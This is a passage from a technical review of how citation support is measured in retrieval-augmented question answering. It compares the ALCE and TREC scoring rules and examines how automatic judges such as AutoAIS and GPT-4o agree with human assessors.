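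Retrieve-then-read has held up less well in its original form. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) tested similar designs on six tasks, including Natural Questions. In each task, all the evidence is in one long document that fits into the model's input. The paper also tested a design where the model reads the whole document and writes the answer and paragraph numbers in one step. The table shows evidence quality averaged over the tasks. The scores mix automatic judgements of support with matches against annotated evidence, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

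| Model | One step | Post-hoc | Retrieve-then-read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 |
| Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters, fine-tuned) | 68.3 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 26.3 | 46.2 | 44.5 |
| Longchat (7 billion) | 10.5 | 40.5 | 36.3 |

Retrieve-then-read came last for the three stronger models. Its retriever passed on only a few paragraphs, usually two, while the other designs let the model read everything. Citing in one step barely reduced answer quality for these three models, which never scored more than half a point below their post-hoc results. The two small models without fine-tuning were much worse at citing for themselves, and did better when a retriever found the evidence afterwards. GPT-4 was tested on only 100 items per task, but the overall pattern is clear.

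Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, instead recommend adding citations after the answer is written for most high-stakes uses. Their best-known comparison tests two elaborate methods on ALCE, a benchmark of questions with cited answers. The method that cites afterwards reached 75% coverage, and the one that cites while writing reached 37%. But the first method also searches repeatedly and verifies its citations, so timing isn't the only difference. Their plain retrieval systems make a fairer comparison, since those that cite while writing and those that cite afterwards both search before the model gets its prompt.

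| Dataset | F1, while writing | F1, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

The system that cites after writing has higher coverage on all four datasets, and the system that cites while writing has a higher F1 on three. The paper defines coverage and citation recall in nearly the same words, as the share of the correct citations that the system finds. Yet on ALCE, the system that cites afterwards has a coverage of 62.0% and a recall of 27.7%, so its coverage advantage is hard to interpret.

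Two library specialists checked whether the cited evidence supported every claim in an answer. Averaged over all methods and datasets, 78% of answers passed when citations were added after the answer was written, and 69% passed when citations were written as part of the answer.

Saxena and colleagues also conclude that retrieval matters more than the timing of citations. On FEVER, retrieval raised the F1 of citing while writing from 27.2% to 76.9%. But on ALCE, the system that cites afterwards scored 88.1% without retrieval and 34.0% with it, a drop the paper doesn't explain.

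Nearly all their methods use Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, which probably explains much of the conflict with the 2024 study. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, tested 18 models ranging widely in strength, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model got 20 documents and had to answer and cite in one step. The researchers knew which documents held the evidence, so they needed no automatic judge. They measured the share of the evidence documents that a model cited on the questions it answered correctly. For comparison, they gave two ordinary retrievers the question and the true answer and had them find the evidence afterwards.

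When one document was enough, almost every model above 3 billion parameters found it. The models differed on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require two to four paragraphs. GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the evidence there, while the better retriever found 70.4%. Llama-3.1-8B cited 54.3%, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B cited 49.1%. GPT-5.2 still leads, at 80.2%, when its wrong answers are included. This suggests that using a retriever to add citations afterwards helps weak models and hurts strong ones. It also fits the 2022 finding that good passages are hard to find after the answer is written, although the retrievers here were given the right answer.

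The models tended to miss evidence that didn't contain the answer itself. For example, one question asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that the capital is Kinshasa, and another dates a coup there to 28 March 2004. A model that cites only the second has the right answer but incomplete evidence. Retrievers did comparatively well at finding the earlier documents in such chains, because they also search with the words of the question. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore combined a model's own citations with scores from retrievers and from the model's attention (the weights it gives to parts of its input). The combination had the best average for each of the six models tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters.

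The size of the cited unit matters as well. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) scored both the choice of document and the choice of exact words in it. They compared a system that answers first and then retrieves supporting sentences with ReClaim, which alternates between writing claims and copying out evidence. On ASQA, which contains ambiguous general questions, retrieving afterwards was better at finding the right words, with an F1 of 75.1% against 58.2% for the better version of ReClaim. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, it scored only 16.8%, against 44.0% for ReClaim. This may be partly because ASQA has an average of only 1.6 documents to search per question, while BioASQ has five. Both systems ran on small open models, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

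The dataset may also partly explain the weak link between exact match and AIS. Buchmann and Gurevych found a correlation of 0.745 between answer scores and citation scores across models and tasks. Their questions have answers that are easy to check, and many of the questions are about invented people and events, so outdated answer keys are less of a problem than in Natural Questions. However, some of this correlation must come from easy tasks raising both scores.

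Systems still often give correct answers with bad evidence, a mismatch missing from the 2022 examples. Buchmann and colleagues read the 50 GPT-3.5 answers with the lowest support scores on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. Many of the answers were correct, but 46 cited insufficient evidence.

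## Automatic judges of support

Human rating is slow, and developers have to pay for it again with each version of a system they compare. Bohnet and colleagues therefore also scored their systems with AutoAIS, which replaces the raters with an entailment model. Many later evaluators use general-purpose language models instead. Both kinds of judge rank systems much as people do but disagree with people on a large share of individual answers.

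### How AutoAIS works

In AutoAIS, the cited paragraph is the premise, the question and answer together form the hypothesis, and a model classifies whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For the question "who does marge's voice on the simpsons" and the answer "Julie Kavner", the model in effect classifies whether the paragraph entails that Julie Kavner does Marge's voice on *The Simpsons*.

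The model is a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, which two of the paper's co-authors fine-tuned on six datasets of labelled text pairs, including FEVER. T5 normally replies by writing text. Here the program fixes the reply to the positive label and reads off the probability that the model gives it. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as support (1) and anything lower as no support (0). The system's score is the average over the *n* questions:

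*E*ᴬ[*g*] = (1/*n*) × Σ AutoAIS(*x*ᵢ, *g*(*x*ᵢ))

If three answers get probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.48, the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, and the score is 67%. The answer at 0.48 gets the same verdict as an answer at 0.01 would.

The 0.96 correlation between AutoAIS and the raters is for whole systems' scores. For the best retrieve-then-read system, for example, AutoAIS gave 66.3%, within a point of the raters' score. But when Bohnet and colleagues compared the verdicts question by question within each system, the correlation was much lower and varied more. They recommend using AutoAIS during development, provided it isn't also a component of the system, and warn against relying on single verdicts.

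Even the system scores differ systematically. AutoAIS scores were on average less than one point below the raters' scores for the ten versions that searched with a neural retriever, but five points below for the seven that used BM25. The best post-hoc system beat the low-resource one by 7 points in the raters' scores and by 12 in the AutoAIS scores. A developer with only the automatic scores would overestimate the benefit of the better retriever and the extra training examples.

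### How errors cancel

A judge's wrong verdicts can balance out in a system's score. To see when, let *s* be the share of supported answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of unsupported answers that it accepts by mistake. If a share *p* of a system's answers is really supported, the judge will report

score = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.3, and 60 of a system's 100 answers are supported. The judge accepts 48 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40, so it reports the correct rate of 60%. It misjudges 24 answers, but the 12 supported answers it rejects balance the 12 unsupported answers it accepts.

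Suppose a weaker system has 40 supported answers. The judge accepts 32 of them and 18 of the remaining 60, which gives a score of 50%. It still ranks the two systems correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 10. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, any other system would fall on the same straight line, and the Pearson correlation with the true scores would be 1. A high correlation therefore suggests that the judge makes mistakes at similar rates for every system, not that the mistakes are rare.

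In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) train a small judge for each corpus. For examples of support, they have a language model write questions and answers about the corpus's passages. For counterexamples, they pair passages with answers that belong to other passages, or have the model write an answer that contradicts the passage. They then correct the judge's average using prediction-powered inference, as Hofer and colleagues later did with the 2022 ratings.

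They tested this on two of the datasets that Rashkin and colleagues' raters had labelled, with 200 human labels for each correction.

| Dataset | Answers | Judge's accuracy | Estimated share supported | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 707 | 62.5% | 0.478 | 0.458 |
| CNN/DM | 510 | 84.0% | 0.835 | 0.859 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, the judge was wrong about more than a third of the answers, but the estimate still came within two points of the true value. On CNN/DM, the accuracy looks better, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 85.9%.

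The human labels probably account for most of the estimate's accuracy. With 200 random labels and no judge, the standard error for Wizard of Wikipedia would be about 3.5 points, so a two-point error is unremarkable. A judge this weak may even make the estimate worse. The correction averages differences that are 0 when the human label and the judge's verdict agree and +1 or −1 when they don't. If the judge errs 37.5% of the time, equally often in each direction, the standard error of the correction is about 4.3 points, which is larger than the standard error from the labels alone.

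The method does better with a more accurate judge. In other tests, Saad-Falcon and colleagues' judges decided whether passages and answers were relevant to the question, and were right 68% to 97% of the time. ARES's rankings of nine artificial systems, made with 300 human labels in total, were better on average than rankings made with 150 labels for each system. But judges trained on Natural Questions ranked systems badly when tested on other languages (a Kendall's tau of 0.33) or computer code (0.28).

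### Experts against AutoAIS

The errors cancel only if *s* and *f* are about the same for every system, and they are not for long answers to specialist questions. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 484 people with training and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields. These experts wrote questions from their own work and judged each sentence of six systems' answers. The researchers compared the experts' labels with those from the same kind of entailment model that Bohnet and colleagues had used. They then fine-tuned the model on part of the experts' labels and tested it again on the rest.

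In the table, precision is measured over the claims that the model accepted, and recall over those that the experts accepted.

| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Precision, fine-tuned (%) | Recall, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read, Google search | 86 | 74 | 87 | 98 |
| Retrieve-then-read, fixed web corpus | 89 | 59 | 83 | 90 |
| Post-hoc, fixed web corpus | 92 | 28 | 79 | 97 |
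| Bing Chat | 97 | 26 | 90 | 90 |
| Post-hoc, Google search | 87 | 17 | 77 | 95 |
| GPT-4 citing from memory | 33 | 2 | 52 | 32 |
| All | 88 | 38 | 82 | 91 |

When the original model accepted a claim, the experts usually did too, but it missed most of the claims they accepted. How many it missed depended heavily on the system, which distorts comparisons between systems. If the experts accepted 100 claims from each of the two systems that use Google search, the model would accept about 86 from the one that searches first and about 20 from the one that searches afterwards.

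Some errors come from evidence spread over several sources. One sentence in a Bing Chat answer lists two groups of radiological signs of fetal death and cites a separate source for each. The expert accepted the sentence, but the model rejected it. Other errors involve background knowledge. One claim is that baking soda or calcium carbonate will raise the pH of water. According to the cited passage, alkalis raise the pH of a swimming pool, and it names baking soda but not calcium carbonate. The expert accepted the claim, knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali.

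The model may not have been wrong to reject the claim about the pool, since a rater following Rashkin and colleagues' strict instructions could well have rejected it too. The low recall therefore partly reflects two different standards of support. Fine-tuning raised recall from 38% to 91%, so the experts' standard was consistent enough for a model to learn, but this doesn't show that it was the right standard. Only one expert judged each claim. Malaviya and colleagues checked 60 questions in each of two fields and agreed with more than 85% of the labels of most kinds, but they were reviewing existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch.

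### What automatic judges get wrong

Most early judges gave only a yes or a no, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023). *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits the "no" into two categories. A citation is "contradictory" if it conflicts with the statement and "extrapolatory" if it gives too little support. The distinction matters to developers because a contradiction usually means the system misread its source, while missing support may mean it never found a supporting source.

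Yue and colleagues tried two kinds of judge, which they call AttrScore: a prompted large language model, and a smaller model fine-tuned on data from related tasks such as fact-checking and summarisation. They tested the judges on real answers from New Bing, Microsoft's AI search engine, across 12 subject areas. The judges often overlooked small details and context in the source, ignored numbers, or failed at operations such as arithmetic. Such a judge would probably miss the difference between "1904" and "late 1904", and have trouble checking the total running time of *The Lord of the Rings*. Yue and colleagues suggest giving judges external tools for calculation and logic.

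These studies are hard to compare because each used its own labels and test data, a problem that Li and colleagues built their benchmark to solve. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a way to generate test and training items automatically, which produced 161,174 of them. The method starts from a knowledge graph, a database of facts of the form "*A* stands in relation *R* to *B*", and from existing questions whose answers follow from those facts. A language model turns the facts behind an answer into prose, which serves as a supportive citation. Deleting one of the facts makes the citation partially supportive, replacing the answer with another name makes it contradictory, and substituting unrelated facts makes it irrelevant. The label is therefore known in advance, without a human judge.

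In one example of partial support, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the citation lists him among the film's stars without naming his role.

Hu and colleagues tested 25 judges. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for some of them.

| Judge | Supportive | Partial | Contradictory | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
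| GPT-4, with examples in the prompt | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with examples | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with examples | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Partial support was the hardest category, and judges without fine-tuning often labelled it as full support. Many relied on words shared by the answer and the citation. In one case, the answer names the soundtrack of a video game, but the citation only names a designer who worked on the game. Judges accepted it because the game's title and "video game" appear in both. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

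Much of what the fine-tuned models learned was specific to this benchmark. A fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model chose the right one of four labels for 93% of the generated data, but for only 38% of the 215 real system outputs that Hu and colleagues labelled by hand. AutoAIS was right on 54% of the real outputs, though it only had to decide between support and no support. For 200 partially supported answers, people found that the citations backed 58% of the individual facts, while GPT-4 estimated 84% and the fine-tuned models 18% or 19%.

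To support their automatic labels, Hu and colleagues had people relabel 300 items. The judges' scores against the human labels and their scores against the automatic labels had a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks judges fairly. But the correlation is between averages, so errors in individual labels can cancel out, as errors in a judge's verdicts can.

### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

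A general language model can judge support from a prompt, without special training. For the 2024 TREC evaluation, Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o one sentence of an answer and one cited passage at a time, drawn from 45 submissions covering 36 topics. They prompted it to apply the "according to" test and choose one of the three grades of support that NIST's assessors used. To save money, GPT-4o and the assessors judged only the first passage that each sentence cited, which penalises a sentence whose support is divided among several passages.

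On 22 of the topics, the assessors judged support without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The table shows the percentage of their 6,742 sentence-passage pairs in each cell. Thakur and colleagues give five of the nine figures in their text, and the other four can be calculated from the totals for each label.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
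| Partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| Full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 |

The two chose the same label for 56% of the pairs. Given how often each used each label, they would have agreed on about 34% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. Under the strict rule, where partial support counts as failure, they agreed on 74% of the pairs and kappa rises to about 0.47. That is well below the agreement between Rashkin and colleagues' raters, though the material is harder.

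GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. It gave a higher label to 31% of the pairs and a lower one to 13%. With half credit for partial support, its labels average 0.64 and the assessors' average 0.53.

For whole submissions, Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores was above 0.79 for both citation recall and citation precision, so roughly nine in ten pairs of submissions had the same order in both sets. Scores for a submission on a single topic varied much more. GPT-4o would therefore be adequate for finding the better half of the submissions, but not for deciding whether a particular answer had good citations.

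### Who is right when they disagree

Agreement with people is a good test of a judge only if the people are right. To check whether the assessors were right, Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 disputed pairs from scratch, up to 15 from each topic. On the topics where the assessors had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time (kappa 0.29) and with the assessor 31% of the time (kappa −0.03).

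The assessors made some plain mistakes. One found no support for a sentence describing Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate because both were 19, although the passage gives those ages and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". Others accepted statements that the passage did not contain, perhaps because they remembered them from elsewhere. GPT-4o made different errors. It confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and rated sentences as partially supported when they only shared a theme with the passage.

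I hesitate to conclude from this that GPT-4o is the better judge. One person decided all 537 cases, and their standard differed from both the assessors' and GPT-4o's. They found full support in half of the pairs, while the assessors found no support in 47% and GPT-4o chose partial support for about half. The study also left out the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, so it can't detect mistakes that they share. If the same person had accepted all of those shared labels, GPT-4o would be right on about 78% of all pairs and the assessors on about 70%. Both figures are upper limits, since any shared mistake would lower them.

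Another language model, Llama-3.1-405B, labelled the same 537 pairs. On the unaided topics its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Both models may have judged the pairs more carefully than the assessors, but they may also simply share the same tendencies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of their labels. Dietz (2026) considers the second possibility serious enough to make such evaluations invalid, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a judge and a system have similar training data and biases, she argues, the score partly measures whether the text sounds like a language model's. The TREC results don't settle this, since nearly all the submissions used language models.

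### Correcting the machine's labels

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72.1% of 4,165 pairs, and kappa, calculated as before, rose to about 0.57.

Some of that rise may not reflect better judgement. Dietz warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who see a machine's answer before forming their own opinion tend to accept it, especially under time pressure. The two conditions also covered different topics, some of which may have been easier. The assessors still overruled GPT-4o on 28% of the pairs, and they found no support in 1,277 pairs, compared with GPT-4o's 790. When the extra person re-judged a sample of these disagreements, they sided with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37%. Seeing the machine's label apparently did little to make the assessors' objections more reliable.

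Labels people make without a model's help are also imperfect because, as Dietz points out, people get tired, miss details and change their criteria as they go. She proposes that experts first decide which facts a good answer should contain, and that a language model then only checks whether each answer contains them. This keeps the model from influencing the experts' criteria, but her paper describes a prototype and doesn't measure whether its scores are more accurate. The method also checks only what an answer covers, so someone would still have to check the citations.

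### The 2025 comparison

For the 2025 track, the organisers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* compares its labels with those of NIST's assessors on 17 long, multi-part questions. The organisers report a high Kendall's tau between the submission rankings from the two sets of labels and call the model a reliable surrogate for ranking submissions, though scores on individual questions again varied more.

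GPT-OSS was again more lenient than the assessors. More than 50 submissions have scores from both judges, and GPT-OSS gave every one of them a higher citation recall, by about 13 points on average. Because the difference ranged from 2 points to 31, it affected the ranking. One submission came 17th according to the assessors, with 48%, and sixth according to GPT-OSS, with 79%.

Nobody re-judged the disputed labels in 2025, so the assessors may have been too strict, as the extra person's labels suggest they were in 2024. Either way, one correction for all submissions would not be enough, because prediction-powered inference removes a judge's bias only for the kind of answers in the labelled sample. If the bias differs this much between systems, people have to label some answers from each system whose score matters.

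## Scoring long answers with many citations

A long answer can make a dozen statements and cite several passages for each, so besides a reliable judge, evaluators need rules for what counts as a statement, which citations the judge reads, and how to combine the verdicts into a score. The ALCE benchmark and the TREC evaluations use different rules, and the same answer can score very differently under the two.

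Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined citation recall and citation precision in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an audit of commercial products. They treated each sentence as a statement and expected a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted only sentences in which a system describes itself or asks the user a question.

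As with short answers, a system can raise one measure at the expense of the other. For example, citing many pages after every sentence can raise citation recall but lower citation precision.

### ALCE's rules

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built ALCE to score cited answers without human raters. An answer is a series of statements *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, usually one per sentence, and *C*ᵢ is the set of passages that *s*ᵢ cites (at most three, of 100 words each). The judge is an entailment model of the kind used for AutoAIS. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the model finds that the passages in *P*, joined into one text, entail the statement *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

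recall(*s*ᵢ) = 1 if *C*ᵢ contains at least one passage and φ(*C*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) = 1; otherwise 0

The answer's citation recall is the average score of its *n* statements. Because the model processes the cited passages together, several of them can jointly support a statement.

For precision, ALCE looks for citations that do no work. A passage *c* in *C*ᵢ is "irrelevant" if

φ(*c*, *s*ᵢ) = 0 and φ(*C*ᵢ without *c*, *s*ᵢ) = 1

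A citation *c* is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement by itself and the other cited passages support the statement without it. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision is the average score over all citations in the answer. Without the recall condition, citations of unsupported statements would normally score 1. If the cited passages together fail to support a statement, they will normally still fail after one is removed, so none of them would count as irrelevant.

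The rule doesn't penalize citing a second passage that fully supports the same statement. Gao and colleagues intended this because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

The precision rule goes wrong when a statement needs several passages together and some of them overlap. Suppose a statement needs passage A together with either C or D, and cites all three. Without C, A and D still support the statement, so C is judged irrelevant. D is judged irrelevant for the same reason. Only A counts and precision is 1/3, even though the statement needs either C or D. Liu and colleagues' raters could mark a citation as giving partial support, which counted if the citations fully supported the statement together and none did so alone. By that rule, all three citations count and precision is 1.

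### TREC's rules

TREC turns its three grades of support into numbers: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The judge grades only the first passage that each sentence cites. Thakur and colleagues then calculate two scores:

weighted precision = sum of the grades / number of sentences that have a citation

weighted recall = sum of the grades / number of all sentences

A sentence without a citation adds nothing to the sum, so it lowers weighted recall but doesn't change weighted precision. Weighted recall therefore equals weighted precision multiplied by the share of sentences that have a citation.

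The first-citation rule saves money, because participants in 2024 could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, each typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. The organisers preferred to judge one citation per sentence on more topics rather than every citation on a few. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* describes the same grades, formulas and rule.

Under the first-citation rule, precision can't penalize citing too much, because only the first citation is graded. A sentence that cites one good passage gets the same grade as one that cites the same passage followed by 19 useless ones. Thakur and colleagues nevertheless describe precision as a penalty for citing too much.

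### One answer, two sets of scores

Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's solo work, and a system answers in three sentences. Passage A reports that Harrison released his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968. Passage B is about a Beatles tour. Passage C gives Harrison's date of birth.

| Sentence | Cites | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | TREC grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harrison released *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 | 1 (for A) |
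| 2. It was his first solo album, and he was 25 at the time. | A, C | 1 | A: 1, C: 1 | 0.5 (for A) |
| 3. He wrote the music for a film. | nothing | 0 | none | 0 |

Under ALCE, two of the three sentences are supported, so recall is 2/3. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 3/4. B is irrelevant because A supports sentence 1 without it. A and C both count in sentence 2 because neither supports it alone.

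Under TREC, the grades add up to 1.5, so precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5/3, or 0.50. The judge never sees C, so sentence 2 loses half a point even though its citations fully support it.

If the system lists B before A in sentence 1, a reader would hardly notice, and the ALCE scores don't change, because the formulas don't depend on order. But the TREC judge now reads only the passage about the tour and gives sentence 1 a zero. The grades add up to 0.5, so precision falls to 0.25 and recall to 0.17.

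If the system instead cited a second useless passage at the end of sentence 1, ALCE precision would drop to 3/5 while TREC precision stayed at 0.75. ALCE is the better measure of a single answer's citations when the entailment model is reliable. TREC's rule is crude, but it let assessors grade thousands of sentences, and it lowers scores only slightly for systems that cite their best source first.

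### Claims inside a sentence

Both methods score whole sentences, though one sentence can make several claims. Liu and colleagues gave the example "Cups can be made of glass[1] or plastic[2]" and left finer scoring to others. *ALiiCE* (2024) scores the separate claims in answers that place citations in the middle of sentences. It parses each sentence into a tree that links each word to the word it depends on, then removes the parts that belong to other citations. In the example, this leaves "Cups can be made of glass" for the first citation and "Cups can be made of plastic" for the second. An entailment model checks each claim against only the passages cited for it, and the recall and precision rules are otherwise the same as ALCE's.

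Sentence-level scoring can reject a good citation. Suppose a sentence makes two claims and cites passage 3 for the first and passage 4 for the second. Passage 3 supports both claims, but passage 4 supports only the second. Under ALCE's rule, passage 4 is irrelevant because it doesn't support the whole sentence and passage 3 alone does. Yet the system correctly placed passage 4 next to the claim it supports, and the citation counts as relevant when an entailment model checks that claim separately.

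Sentence-level scoring can also accept bad citations. If the system swapped the two sources in the sentence about cups, the sentence would still get full marks under ALCE because the passages together support it. Both citations would fail if each claim were scored separately.

These two effects would raise precision and lower recall, which is the pattern in the results. The table covers only answers with mid-sentence citations, each written by a model given five passages.

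| Dataset and model | Recall, by sentence | Recall, by claim | Precision, by sentence | Precision, by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA: GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | 75.4 | 67.2 | 74.2 |
| ASQA: GPT-4 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 66.1 | 75.7 |
| ASQA: LLaMA-3-8B | 60.3 | 56.9 | 57.9 | 64.3 |
| ELI5: GPT-3.5 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| ELI5: GPT-4 | 44.6 | 40.5 | 38.7 | 46.2 |

ELI5 consists of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which usually need an explanation of a paragraph or more.

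The grammatical parsing makes mistakes, but they rarely affect the results. From a sentence about radiological signs of fetal death, for example, the program produced the garbled claim that the signs "include gas Deuel's halo sign". When a language model cleaned up all 5,858 claims, the entailment model's output changed for only 37.

The larger limitation is that the method seldom applies. Models usually put all of a sentence's citations at the end, so the program finds only one group and leaves the sentence whole. In one GPT-3.5 setting on ELI5, only 8% of answers had a citation anywhere else. The definition also scores only groups of citations, so it doesn't specify how to treat a sentence that has none.

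### Search engines and language models in 2023

Liu and colleagues collected answers from four commercial products in February and March 2023, using 1,450 queries. The queries included Google searches from Natural Questions, new posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualification test rated the answers by applying the "according to" test to each sentence and its citations.

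| Product | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

The best-known result is that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. YouChat, which rarely cited anything, lowers that average considerably; the other three products averaged 65%. NeevaAI also declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered nearly all of them, so the products weren't scored on quite the same set of queries.

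Recall was 63.4% for Natural Questions with short answers and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions, which usually have no ready answer on any web page.

Raters found the products with more precise citations less useful, with a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness. This is weak evidence of a general rule because it comes from four products whose usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But Liu and colleagues found a plausible mechanism. Bing Chat copied or closely paraphrased its sources more than the others did, and sources nearly always support text copied from them. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but didn't answer the question.

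Gao and colleagues tested language models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. ASQA's questions are ambiguous, and each needs several short answers. QAMPARI's questions ask for lists, such as the films in which the actress Gong Li appears, and each item in the list counts as a statement. Each cell in the table gives citation recall and then citation precision, in per cent.

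| System | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 73.6 / 72.5 | 20.5 / 20.9 | 51.1 / 50.0 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 84.8 / 81.6 | 21.2 / 21.4 | 69.3 / 67.8 |
| GPT-4, 5 passages | 68.5 / 75.6 | 25.9 / 27.0 | 44.0 / 50.1 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 73.0 / 76.5 | 27.4 / 28.5 | 48.5 / 53.4 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B, 5 passages | 62.9 / 61.3 | 15.1 / 15.6 | 38.3 / 37.9 |
| ChatGPT from memory, citations added afterwards | 26.7 / 26.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 15.5 / 15.5 |

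Citation scores on QAMPARI are low for all models, probably more because of wrong answers than poor citing. Only 20.8% of the items ChatGPT listed were in the answer key, and a wrong item is unlikely to have a supporting passage.

The last row is a post-hoc system. Its recall and precision are identical because each statement has exactly one citation, and a lone citation can't be irrelevant under ALCE's definition. Its answers were good, covering 18.6% of the reference claims on ELI5, against 12.0% when ChatGPT read five passages first. Bohnet and colleagues' post-hoc system had also produced good answers with weaker citations. Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers from memory were often correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the retriever to find a match.

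The second row overstates the improvement, because the same entailment model chose the answers and scored them. For each question, the system wrote four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. Gao and colleagues also had people rate a sample. On ASQA, choosing the best of four raised the automatic recall by 8.6 points and the human recall by 4.6. On ELI5 the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. The method does improve citations, but almost half of the automatic gain on ASQA came from choosing answers that the entailment model overrated.

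ALCE reports fluency and correctness next to the citation scores, because a system could get nearly perfect citations by copying out the top passage.

### TREC in 2024 and 2025

The systems submitted to TREC in 2024 answered questions from recent Bing search logs, using a corpus of 113.5 million web passages. The scores below are for the two highest-scoring submissions and three baselines that the organisers submitted. They come from the NIST assessors who judged answers on 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

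| Submission | Weighted precision | Weighted recall | Sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IITD-IRL | 0.793 | 0.793 | 4.8 |
| TREMA-UNH | 0.777 | 0.777 | 13.5 |
| Baseline, GPT-4o | 0.654 | 0.401 | 14.2 |
| Baseline, Command R+ | 0.642 | 0.583 | 11.7 |
| Baseline, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.568 | 0.556 | 7.5 |

The GPT-4o baseline lost recall by leaving many sentences uncited. It ranked first of the three baselines and eighth of all 45 submissions by precision, but only 27th by recall. Dividing its recall by its precision gives the share of its sentences that had a citation, about 61%, or roughly nine sentences in a typical answer of 14. Command R+ cited sources for about 91% of its sentences and had higher recall than GPT-4o, though its citations were slightly less accurate.

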